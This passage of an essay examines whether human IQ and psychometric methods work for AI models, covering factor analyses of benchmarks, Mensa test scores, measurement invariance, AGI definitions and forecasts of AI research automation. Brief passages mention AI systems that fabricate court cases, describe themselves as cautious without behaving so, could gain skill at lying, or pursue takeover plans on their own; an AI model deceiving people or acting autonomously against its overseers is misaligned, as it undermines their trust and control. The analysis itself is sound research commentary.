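Removing the effect of release date does not remove the effect of size, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in size. A company may sell a large, expensive model alongside a small, cheap one that is worse at nearly everything. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. The logarithm of this count accounts for about 64% of the variance in *CogBattery*'s first component. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the raw count accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the general factor, and most of the improvement comes before 10 billion parameters.

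Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that model size predicted. At that average, the first component still accounts for at least 51% of the variance, about as much as g does in people.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor a proxy for size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor dominated the others and accounted for 72% of the variance common to the tasks. In his preferred model, he found two main factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But that model both takes account of size and rescales the scores so that differences near the top and bottom count for more. When he applied only the rescaling, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so the split comes from the rescaling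 and is not evidence about size.

Even if model size completely explained the general factor, the factor could still be real. A psychologist who found that brain size accounted for all of g would have discovered its cause. We would still need to know why bigger models are better at so many things. A bigger network might have more of some single ability, or it might have room for more separate skills. Thomson's sampling theory of g showed that separate skills can also produce a general factor.

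Differences in the amount and quality of training text can explain why some models are better than others across many subjects. The text covers nearly every subject, so a company that gathers more of it, or cleans it better, will usually improve its model's law, chemistry and programming together, even if no ability links the three. Krakauer notes that companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, but the text they share can't explain why some models are better than others.

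Companies mostly keep the number of parameters in their leading models secret. Zhu had figures for the computing power used to train some of these models, and found that they added little beyond release date. We would expect this if companies use more computing power each year, because release date and computing power would then carry much the same information.

### Deep and contingent worlds

The last possible cause is that developers improve many abilities at once. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes completely different work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things,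 so developers work on all of the abilities.

AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialized programs at many language tasks without being trained separately for each one. This is good evidence that some abilities improve together.

Nobody has found that current models fit the pure deep world, where developers can only raise or lower one general ability. Claudiness is weak evidence against it, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents, and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found clearer evidence against it in instruction tuning, which is extra training to make a model follow requests. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50).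 In a pure deep world, both would have moved in the same direction.

Epoch AI points out that AI companies are investing heavily in specialized practice environments for particular industries. This spending doesn't settle whether practice in one field improves all the others. Companies would have less reason to invest this way if it did, but they might also be doing so because such training transfers well and they have run out of cheaper ways to improve a model.

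Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have seen in training. The scores should follow general capability in the deep world but not in the contingent world. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. There is also a selection effect, since a new benchmark attracts more attention when the best models do badly on it.

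Haznitrama and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to this test. They gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, and the overall results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, Raven's matrices shown as images, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be 0.6, and the models were generally worse with images than with text. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that the general factor extends to tasks outside the usual benchmarks.

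An experiment would separate the causes better than further analysis of leaderboards. Researchers could give several copies of one trained model the same amount of extra training, each in a different field, such as programming, law or biology. They would then test these copies and an untouched one on new problems in those fields and in others where none had extra training. The copies would have the same size and original data and nearly the same date, so none of these could explain differences in their results.

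If the general factor is deep, every copy would improve by about the same amount at everything, whereas if it is contingent, the copy trained on programming would improve at programming but not at law. A mixed result seems most likely, and it would show how far training in each field carries over to the others. To separate the effects of model size and training data, researchers would also need models of different sizes trained on the same text, and models of the same size trained on different text.

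None of the factor analyses includes such an experiment, though Burnell and colleagues suggest testing modified versions of the same model. Kearns acknowledges that his data can't establish causes. The companies that train leading models are in the best position to run the experiment, because they already make many versions of each model.

Whether the general factor is deep or contingent matters less for ordinary forecasts than for predicting abilities that developers aren't trying to improve. Even if it is contingent, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board for as long as developers can afford to work on everything. If it is deep, a company that trains a model only to program better will also make it better at lying and strategy. If it is contingent, the model would improve at those only if something in its training happened to teach them.

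## What an IQ test result says about an AI system

Even if AI models have a strong general factor, we can't infer from that what an IQ of 136 means for a machine. We use a person's IQ to predict things the test didn't measure, such as how well they will do at university. Some models now get scores that would be very high for a person, but we can make the same predictions about them only if the test works the same way for models, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't.

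### The published scores

TrackingAI, an independent website, gives language models the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. The test consists of 35 visual puzzles. Models that accept images get the original puzzles, and the others get descriptions in words. If a model refuses to answer, the site may ask up to ten times and counts the latest answer.

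The results for April 2026, which Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists in full, include eight models in both formats:

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
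| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT-5.4 Pro's 73 is so far below its other score that something probably went wrong in that test run. But Claude 4.6 Opus also has a gap of 48 points. If people took the puzzles in both formats and their scores correlated at 0.8, the differences between their two scores would have an SD of about 9.5 points. A 48-point gap would then be about five SDs, and fewer than one person in a million would have one that large.

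These puzzles are public, so they and their answers may be in models' training data. TrackingAI therefore also uses a second, unpublished set. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public puzzles and 116 on the unpublished ones, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 scores 136 or more, and about one in seven scores 116 or more.

Scores on the unpublished puzzles have risen since. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a best score of 130 in spring 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that by July two versions of GPT-5.6 had reached 136 and Claude Fable 5 had reached 130. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the progress. The 20-point gap for o3 isn't a reliable measure of memorization, because one set of puzzles may be harder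 than the other.

Keeping puzzles private prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet notes that this problem is much older than language models. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric analogy questions from intelligence tests because Evans had worked out the general form of the solution himself and written it into the program.

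Matrix puzzles test only one kind of reasoning, whereas a full IQ test covers several. In 2024, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google gave language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test for adults. Most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory and the 98th on verbal comprehension. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, the models that accepted images scored between the 0.1st and the 10th percentile. Those models are now old, but their working-memory scores show why a very high score can mean little.

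### Measurement invariance

To test working memory, a psychologist reads out a string of digits and asks the person to repeat it. The person has to remember the digits after hearing them. A language model receives the digits as text that stays in its input while it answers, so it only has to copy them, as a person could if the digits were written on a card.

The test lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has this property across two groups if members with the same underlying ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, give the definition as

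F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability, g is the group (not the g of IQ research), and F is the distribution of scores.

A simple equation for a test score is X = α + λξ + ε, where α is the average score, ξ is ability, λ is how much the score rises with ability, and ε is noise. Suppose the average adult can repeat seven digits, each extra standard deviation of working memory adds one more, and the longest string in the test has nine. For people, X = 7 + ξ + ε, so someone who repeats nine digits probably has a very good working memory. An AI system that copies its input gets nine whatever its working memory, so its λ is zero and we can't infer ξ from its score.

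Low scores can mislead in the same way. A blind person would fail a test of printed matrix puzzles, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason. A model may similarly fail because it reads images badly.

Even the conversion to IQ depends on the format. The norms for Mensa Norway's puzzles presumably come from people who looked at the pictures. People seem to find matrix puzzles made of symbols much harder. In a small pilot by Haznitrama and colleagues, volunteers solved about 44% of these, compared with an average of 81% for people on a set of picture puzzles. If verbal descriptions are also harder for people, a model that reads the puzzles in words would get a lower IQ under the picture norms than if TrackingAI ranked it against people who had read the same descriptions.

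### What a short test predicts

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities correlate. If a matrix test correlates at 0.5 with another test, someone who scores 136 on the first (2.4 SDs above the mean) has an expected score of 118 on the second (1.2 SDs). To make the same calculation for a model, we need the mean, SD and correlation among models rather than the human figures.

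The correlation among models could be much lower. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between image matrix scores and general benchmark results across ten models. At that correlation, a model 2.4 SDs above the average model on the matrices would be only about 0.2 SDs above average in general. The same matrix scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. An image matrix test may therefore predict results on other visual puzzles and little else.

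A short test could still be useful for models. Across models, scores on one standard benchmark predict scores on others well, so researchers could choose a few tasks that predict the rest and calibrate them on models.

IQ tests also leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, because questions that everyone answers correctly don't help to rank people. Someone with an IQ of 136 can almost certainly remember what happened this morning, so IQ tests don't need to measure this. Professional exams rest on similar assumptions. A bar exam doesn't test whether candidates make up court cases, since people who know enough law to pass rarely do. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming penalized for citing fake cases that an AI system had produced.

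Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam is meant to check abilities that we take for granted in people. It tests whether models answer simple questions consistently across repeated attempts and slight variations (Levytam, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, 2026). The best of the 18 models solved nearly every type of question at least once, but none got every attempt right (Techkoll, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test*, 2026). Getting every attempt right is a strict standard, since a person answering hundreds of easy questions would probably make some mistakes too.

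### Basic cognitive tasks

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave their ten models two tests that psychologists use to study memory and flexibility. In the spatial working memory test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes without reason. In the card-sorting test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the rule from feedback. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning.

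The models don't retain earlier turns, so the researchers included the full history of moves in the input. This removed the need to remember past moves, which is what makes the box test hard for people. Eleven volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see the history. Even with the history, several models scored close to zero on the hardest version with images.

GPT-5 probably had trouble reading the images in a study by Haznitrama and colleagues. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the image, although the text contained nothing new. When the tasks were in text, the best models matched or beat the human volunteers on all three tests. These results are a reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that models struggle to use information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember it.

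The answer format also affected how the models ranked. On the same 200 text matrices, Grok 4 Fast got 69% with multiple-choice answers and 55.5% when it had to write its own. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%. GPT-5 therefore ranked last of the three with multiple-choice answers and first with written ones. With 200 puzzles, GPT-5's gain could be due to chance, but the other two models' falls are probably too large for that.

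A single run can be just as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. People's scores also vary from day to day, but few people would alternate between near failure and near success on an easy task.

Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to score lower on the versions of the tests that people found harder. Their rank correlations with the human results were 0.72 and 0.79, and the typical correlation between two people is about 0.79. The other eight models had correlations that were near zero or negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models, so human-like patterns of difficulty may become more common as models improve, but two models and 11 volunteers are too few to establish this.

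### How to decide whether a test is valid

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three ways to judge this. On the strictest account, the ability must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is hard to show for language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow skills such as addition but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. On another account, a test is valid if the evidence supports the way people use its scores. He objects that this leaves the ability too loosely defined.

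He prefers an account that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a nomological network, a set of stated relations to other abilities and to particular tasks. A network for reasoning might predict that a system good at logical deduction will also be good at continuing number sequences, and that both skills will correlate with working memory. Researchers should draw up the network before they write the test, then check whether the predicted relations hold. Checking is easier with models than with people, since a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

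Freiesleben would start from a human network, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which places broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below g. This would keep the word "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, though he accepts that the network for models may differ. If a predicted relation doesn't hold, researchers will have to decide whether they wrote a bad test or the model's abilities are organized differently, and they can't determine this from the correlations alone.

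Sühr and colleagues would instead start from how models differ from one another. They also warn against validating a new intelligence benchmark by showing that it correlates with older ones, because if the older ones mainly track how much computation went into training, the new one may too. Defining traits specifically for models avoids imposing a human structure on them, but it also makes models harder to compare with people, which is the comparison most readers of an AI's IQ score want.

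Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks could reduce the effect of flaws in any one of them. This works well for unrelated errors, such as wrong answer keys. It works less well for contamination, because training on test questions nearly always raises scores, and averaging doesn't remove errors in the same direction.

### Evidence from personality and attitude tests

Most studies that directly check how human tests work on AI models use questionnaires about personality or attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about IQ tests. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive. A factor for open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item, but only about 6% in GPT-4's. However, the human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's comes from random variation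 in one model's answers. We might find a similar drop if one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times.

Two larger studies compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral values. A model's sexism score, for example, should predict how it writes reference letters for men and women. None of the tests predicted behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative.

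The mismatch between models' self-reports and their behaviour seems to persist even when the questions are about model behaviour rather than human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The models' answers formed five very consistent factors, but these had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour.

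These results show that a test can be very consistent without being valid. A model can describe itself as cautious without being so, but an IQ test requires it to solve unfamiliar puzzles, so the results don't show that IQ tests fail in the same way.

### Scoring AI on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and bases its definition on human psychometrics. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It uses CHC theory to divide this range into ten broad abilities worth 10% each, so an AGI would score 100%.

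| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores avoid some of the problems with IQ because they don't rank a model within a human population or rely on the assumption that success in one area implies success in another. Working with text counts for only 2 of the 10 points for working memory, so a model that can only repeat digits gets little credit. The list also includes abilities that IQ test designers take for granted in adults, such as remembering the ending of a story from the day before.

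Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can reword questions or write new ones if they suspect that a company has trained on the test. But people grade much of the performance by hand, and different graders may give different totals.

*A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for these two models, and companies have released several stronger ones since. The total score can't show how far a model exceeds people. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points for mathematics, and a model that proved important new theorems would get the same score.

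*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average because a severe weakness in one area usually impairs a person as a whole. It instead raises each score to a power p, takes the mean, and raises the result to the power 1/p, using different values of p. With p = 1, this is the simple average. With p = 0.5, weak areas count for more, and GPT-5 falls from 57% to about 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 15%. As p approaches 0, both fall to zero because neither has any points for long-term memory storage.

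The objection is a good reason to look at the weakest scores, but we can't use it to choose p. Human IQ tests also add up subtest scores, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concede that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

They also think some of the ways models get around their weaknesses create an illusion of generality. For example, developers often make up for a model's inability to store new memories by putting a large amount of text into its input, but this is expensive and may fail on tasks that last for weeks. This matters less if we want to know what a model can do than if we want to know which abilities it has, since a person with a poor memory and a good notebook can still run a business.

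*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves of the fixed list of ten abilities because nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails. But it points out that the definition doesn't require a system to apply its skills in new conditions or to act independently. The definition also leaves open whether a model qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. A system that can make a plan when asked poses a very different takeover risk from one that pursues a plan on its own.

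### Reading results one ability at a time

A human test can still show that a model can solve a certain kind of problem. If the questions are new and the model answers them correctly in repeated runs, it has a skill that many people lack, even if it solves them in a completely different way than people do. This conclusion doesn't require measurement invariance, because it concerns the task and not a hidden trait. To compare the model with people, we also need results from people who took the same version of the test.

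Failures are useful when researchers can find their cause. This is difficult with people, because someone who has taken a test once has had practice. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model can start afresh each time, so researchers can change one feature of a test and compare the results. GPT-5's much higher score on the box test with added text suggests that its main difficulty was with the images, which an overall score would not have shown.

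The same reasoning applies to Claude 4.6 Opus, which scored 130 when the questions were in words and 82 when they were in images. Most likely, it could work out the patterns but often misread the pictures. The two scores average 106, which in a person would suggest fairly ordinary ability in both formats.

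## Whether standard deviations mean anything above the human range

People use IQ to describe how fast AI is improving as well as how good it is. In February 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI models seemed to him to gain about one standard deviation of IQ a year, but added that this was not a scientific claim. The same month, he told a conference in Japan that in a few years people would look back at o3 and be amazed at how bad it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025).

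His impression has held up fairly well on matrix puzzles. Scores on TrackingAI's unpublished set rose from 116 for o3 to 136 for GPT-5.6 in 15 months, or slightly more than one SD a year.

If the trend continues, the numbers will soon lose their meaning. Suppose a model was level with the average person at the start of 2025 and gained one SD a year. In spring 2031 it would pass +6.3 SD, the level we would expect of the highest-scoring person alive. By the start of 2032 it would be at +7 SD, or an IQ of 205. On a normal curve, one person in 780 billion scores that high, and demographers estimate that only about 117 billion people have ever been born.

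Anyone could calculate an IQ of 205 for an AI model from the normal curve, but a test publisher would have nobody at that level to compare it with. Scores of 205 and 220 would both mean only that the model outranks every person.

Real tests have much lower ceilings. Mensa Norway's test gives people no score above 145, a score two models reached in April 2026, and standard IQ tests for adults generally stop at about 160. A publisher could add harder questions, but if no one in the norming sample can answer them, the sample can't show how many SDs a correct answer is worth.

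### Ranks, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by what we can conclude from their numbers. On a rank scale, such as finishing positions in a race, we know that first place beat second but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so the difference between 10° and 20° is the same as between 20° and 30°. But 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so we can say one plank is twice as long as another.

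Some of Altman's later remarks need only a rank scale. Yenidüzen's *Yapay zeka çoğu bilim insanından daha zeki* reports that he said in Abu Dhabi that AI had become smarter than most scientists. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he predicted OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. These remarks leave open which abilities count, and they may be wrong, but they make sense without a unit of intelligence. "One SD a year" needs an interval scale because it implies that each year's gain is as large as the last.

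IQ looks like an interval scale, but its equal steps come from the way publishers fit ranks to a normal curve. We could do the same with money. Take a country where the median income is $40,000 and each SD above the median doubles a person's income, and give everyone an "income quotient" with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15:

| Income quotient | Income |
|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 |
| 115 | $80,000 |
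| 130 | $160,000 |
| 145 | $320,000 |

The step from 100 to 115 is worth $40,000, and the step from 130 to 145 is worth $160,000. We can see this only because we can also measure income in dollars.

Because income is measured in dollars, we can also check whether the rule holds at the extremes. If the doubling continued to +6.3 SD, the highest-paid of 8 billion people would earn about $3 million a year, but some people earn hundreds of times as much. A rule can therefore fit nearly everybody and still be badly wrong about the top. For intelligence in general, we have no unit like the dollar with which to check for such an error.

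IQ isn't a ratio scale either, since it has no true zero. Someone with an IQ of 160 has 1.6 times the average score, but on a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which some admissions tests have used, the same person would score 900, or 1.8 times the average.

### Standard deviations in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates in human SDs and explains its method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an update of the model behind *AI 2027*, simulates how AI systems might automate AI research. In the simulation, AI first replaces a company's programmers. It then matches the company's best researcher at "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

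The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher at 1. It assumes that someone at +3.1 SD, the best of about a thousand, has a taste of 3.7, and that the logarithm of taste is normally distributed. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which must be above the best human researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median:

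s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)]

Here s is the number of SDs above the median. The best researcher is at +3.1 SD, and the SIAR is three times as far from the median, at +9.3 SD. The SIAR's taste is about 51 times the median (3.7³).

On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10²⁰ would be at or above +9.3 SD. To give an AI system such a rank, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing endlessly from the process that produced the company's researchers, for example by sampling parallel Earths. It finds the system's percentile in that imaginary population and converts it to SDs. If each Earth had a thousand such researchers, we would need to search more than 100 million billion Earths to find one at the level of a SIAR.

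The search might also fail, because human brains have physical limits and there may be a level of research taste that none could reach. Any AI system above that level would outrank 100% of the imaginary population, and the conversion would put it an infinite number of SDs above the mean. The model gives +9.3 SD instead because it uses a normal curve, which has no upper limit.

The definition does not depend on the imaginary people, however. When each SD multiplies taste by the same amount, doubling a gap in SDs squares the ratio in taste. The best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so a SIAR needs 3.7², or about 14, times the best researcher's taste. This is a claim about progress per experiment, which researchers could in principle measure. One SD in the model means 53% more value from each experiment, but Altman's SD has no such meaning.

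While AI is within the human range, its rank also matters in the model, because it replaces the researchers it outperforms. A system at +1 SD outperforms 84% of researchers. Once it has passed the best researcher, it has nobody left to replace, and only its taste matters.

Oddly, this definition lets a company change what counts as superintelligent by hiring more researchers. The best researcher at a company with 100 would typically be at about +2.3 SD, and the best at a company with 10,000 at about +3.7 SD. If each SD still multiplied taste by 1.53, a SIAR would need 19 times the median researcher's taste at the smaller company and about 110 times at the larger one.

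The AI Futures Project partly addresses this problem in its definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must meet a similar standard at virtually all cognitive tasks. It compares ASI with the median professional in an imaginary profession, in which everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, has trained for the job. If it used real professions, the standard would vary with the size and competence of each one.

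### Whether taste keeps multiplying

In an online discussion of the model, one reader questioned whether research taste grows exponentially with human standard deviations (SDs). He had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good.

One of the model's developers replied that the full model includes limits on taste, so taste eventually grows more slowly than an exponential. He also cited a survey of 12 people about differences between researchers. Their answers implied that one SD is worth about as much near the top as over the whole upper half of the range. The ratio between the two was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. He advised treating this result with great caution.

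The survey weakly supports a constant multiplier between the median and the best human, but it can't support one beyond the best human, where two thirds of the distance to a SIAR lies. The limits on taste are a better reply, but nobody knows where those limits are.

Another commenter doubted that taste is a general quantity. He described it as a set of rules of thumb that researchers pick up from past experiments, and that go out of date as research moves into new areas. An AI system could learn a great deal at once from every textbook and published paper, but it would then need new experimental results to keep its taste current. If this is right, a company with limited computing power for experiments could not get a taste of 51 just by training a more capable model.

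### How many SDs each doubling buys

Takeoff speed in the model depends heavily on how many SDs of taste AI gains as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would need to match an AI system's performance using today's training methods. Better methods increase it even if the developer buys no more chips.

Two numbers decide whether better taste alone can make progress speed up. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If S is the efficiency of the software, and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, then

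growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so as the software improves, growth speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if m is smaller.

The model's median settings are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But these settings are very uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project, the doublings speed up in 38% of its simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last.

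We can convert m into SDs, since taste doubles about every 1.64 SD. The median setting then amounts to about 0.41 SD for each doubling of effective compute. The table shows what happens if we change this figure and leave β alone:

| SDs gained per doubling of effective compute | Growth in effective compute from best human to SIAR | Time for each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
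| 0.2 | about 2 billion times | 3.0 |
| 0.41 (median setting) | about 40,000 times | 1.2 |
| 0.52 | about 4,000 times | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | about 70 times | 0.7 |

Increasing the rate from 0.41 to 0.52 SD is enough to stop progress from slowing down and cuts the required growth in effective compute by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured AI research taste well enough to tell these two figures apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated the rate from how quickly AI has crossed the human range on various other measures.

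The assumed gap between researchers matters just as much. Suppose AI still gains 0.41 SD per doubling, but the best researcher has 5.3 times the median's taste instead of 3.7. Then m rises to 0.315, and progress again stops slowing down. A wider human range makes takeoff faster in this model because the number of SDs gained is taken as given and each SD represents more ability. People usually cite a wide range as a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

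These calculations cover only taste, but the full model also includes growing computing power and automated programming, which both speed up takeoff. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of AI replacing a company's programmers, and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. In January 2026 the group corrected an error in its comparison with the *AI 2027* model, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower.

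### Chess ratings

A scale for superhuman ability doesn't have to start from a human population. Elo ratings continue past the best humans because programs can play each other. Since gaps in points add up, we can work out a program's lead over the world champion even if the two never play. Elo is an interval scale because its predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

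Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the Elo rating system, assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points. This SD measures variation within one player, not differences between people, so it means the same thing for a program as for a person. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% of the available points.

We can test the definition of a SIAR on chess, a skill that has a real unit. The best humans are about 1,850 rating points above a typical player, so a "superintelligent" chess player would have to be 3,700 points above the best humans, at 6,550. The strongest programs, at roughly 3,600, are only a fifth of the way from the best humans to that level. Yet the best human would expect to score little more than one point in 100 games against them.

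Perfect play may also rate below 6,550, in which case no player could qualify. In a field where performance has a ceiling, a threshold of this kind may be impossible to reach, and a system can be dominant while still far below it.

Elo ratings also become less informative at the top. From normal starting positions, the strongest programs draw most of their games, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

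Outside games, somebody has to decide who won. LMArena rates chatbots by a method similar to the one used in games, with people's votes in place of game results. Once two chatbots' answers are too good for the voters to judge, their ratings show only which one the voters prefer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's capability index treats benchmarks roughly as Elo treats opponents. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and predicts a score of

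1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with C equal to D is expected to score 50%. Epoch set the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, and Epoch puts the recent pace at about 14 points a year. That is close to Altman's one SD, or 15 points, only because of the units Epoch chose. If Epoch had given GPT-5 a score of 200 and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, the same progress would be 49 points a year.

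The index works above the human range as long as there are benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models. Suppose each 10-point gain in capability triples the odds of success on some benchmark. A model that starts at 50% will go to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The last gain raises the score by only 6 percentage points, and a few errors in the answer key could hide it. Epoch then needs harder questions whose answers someone can check.

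Whether the steps are equal depends on the curve fitted to the scores. A different curve might fit about as well and stretch the top of the scale. We also can't use the index to work out what a model at 180 could do that a model at 167 can't, unless we know how hard a task we care about is compared with the benchmarks.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Hours have a true zero, so this is a ratio scale, and a two-hour horizon means tasks twice as long as a one-hour horizon. METR needs people to time the tasks, but it doesn't rank models against a population.

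GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and GPT-5 had roughly three hours in 2025. By May 2026, METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pointed out that the cost of building and timing tasks rises exponentially with their length, and worried that METR would practically give up measuring horizons by 2027.

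It also found two flaws in the method. The people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so an hour at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of work as an hour at the bottom. A model can also get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter horizon.

The second flaw comes from fitting a curve to the results. If a model does better on short tasks but not on long ones, the fitted curve becomes steeper and may cross 50% at a shorter task length.

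A bigger problem is that a horizon may not distinguish between models that beat people at tasks of every length. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the natural way to read a horizon is as the task length beyond which you would do better to hire a person. On that reading, all such models have an infinite horizon, even if one is much better than another.

Kokotajlo prefers a trend in which the doublings get faster, because steady doubling would never reach infinity. In his forecasts, AI fully automates coding in 2034 with steady doubling at the long-run rate, five years later than with accelerating doublings.

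He is also unsure how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and mentions both one month and 100 years. If horizons double every four months from 16 hours, they would reach one working month in a little over a year and 100 working years in about four and a half years.

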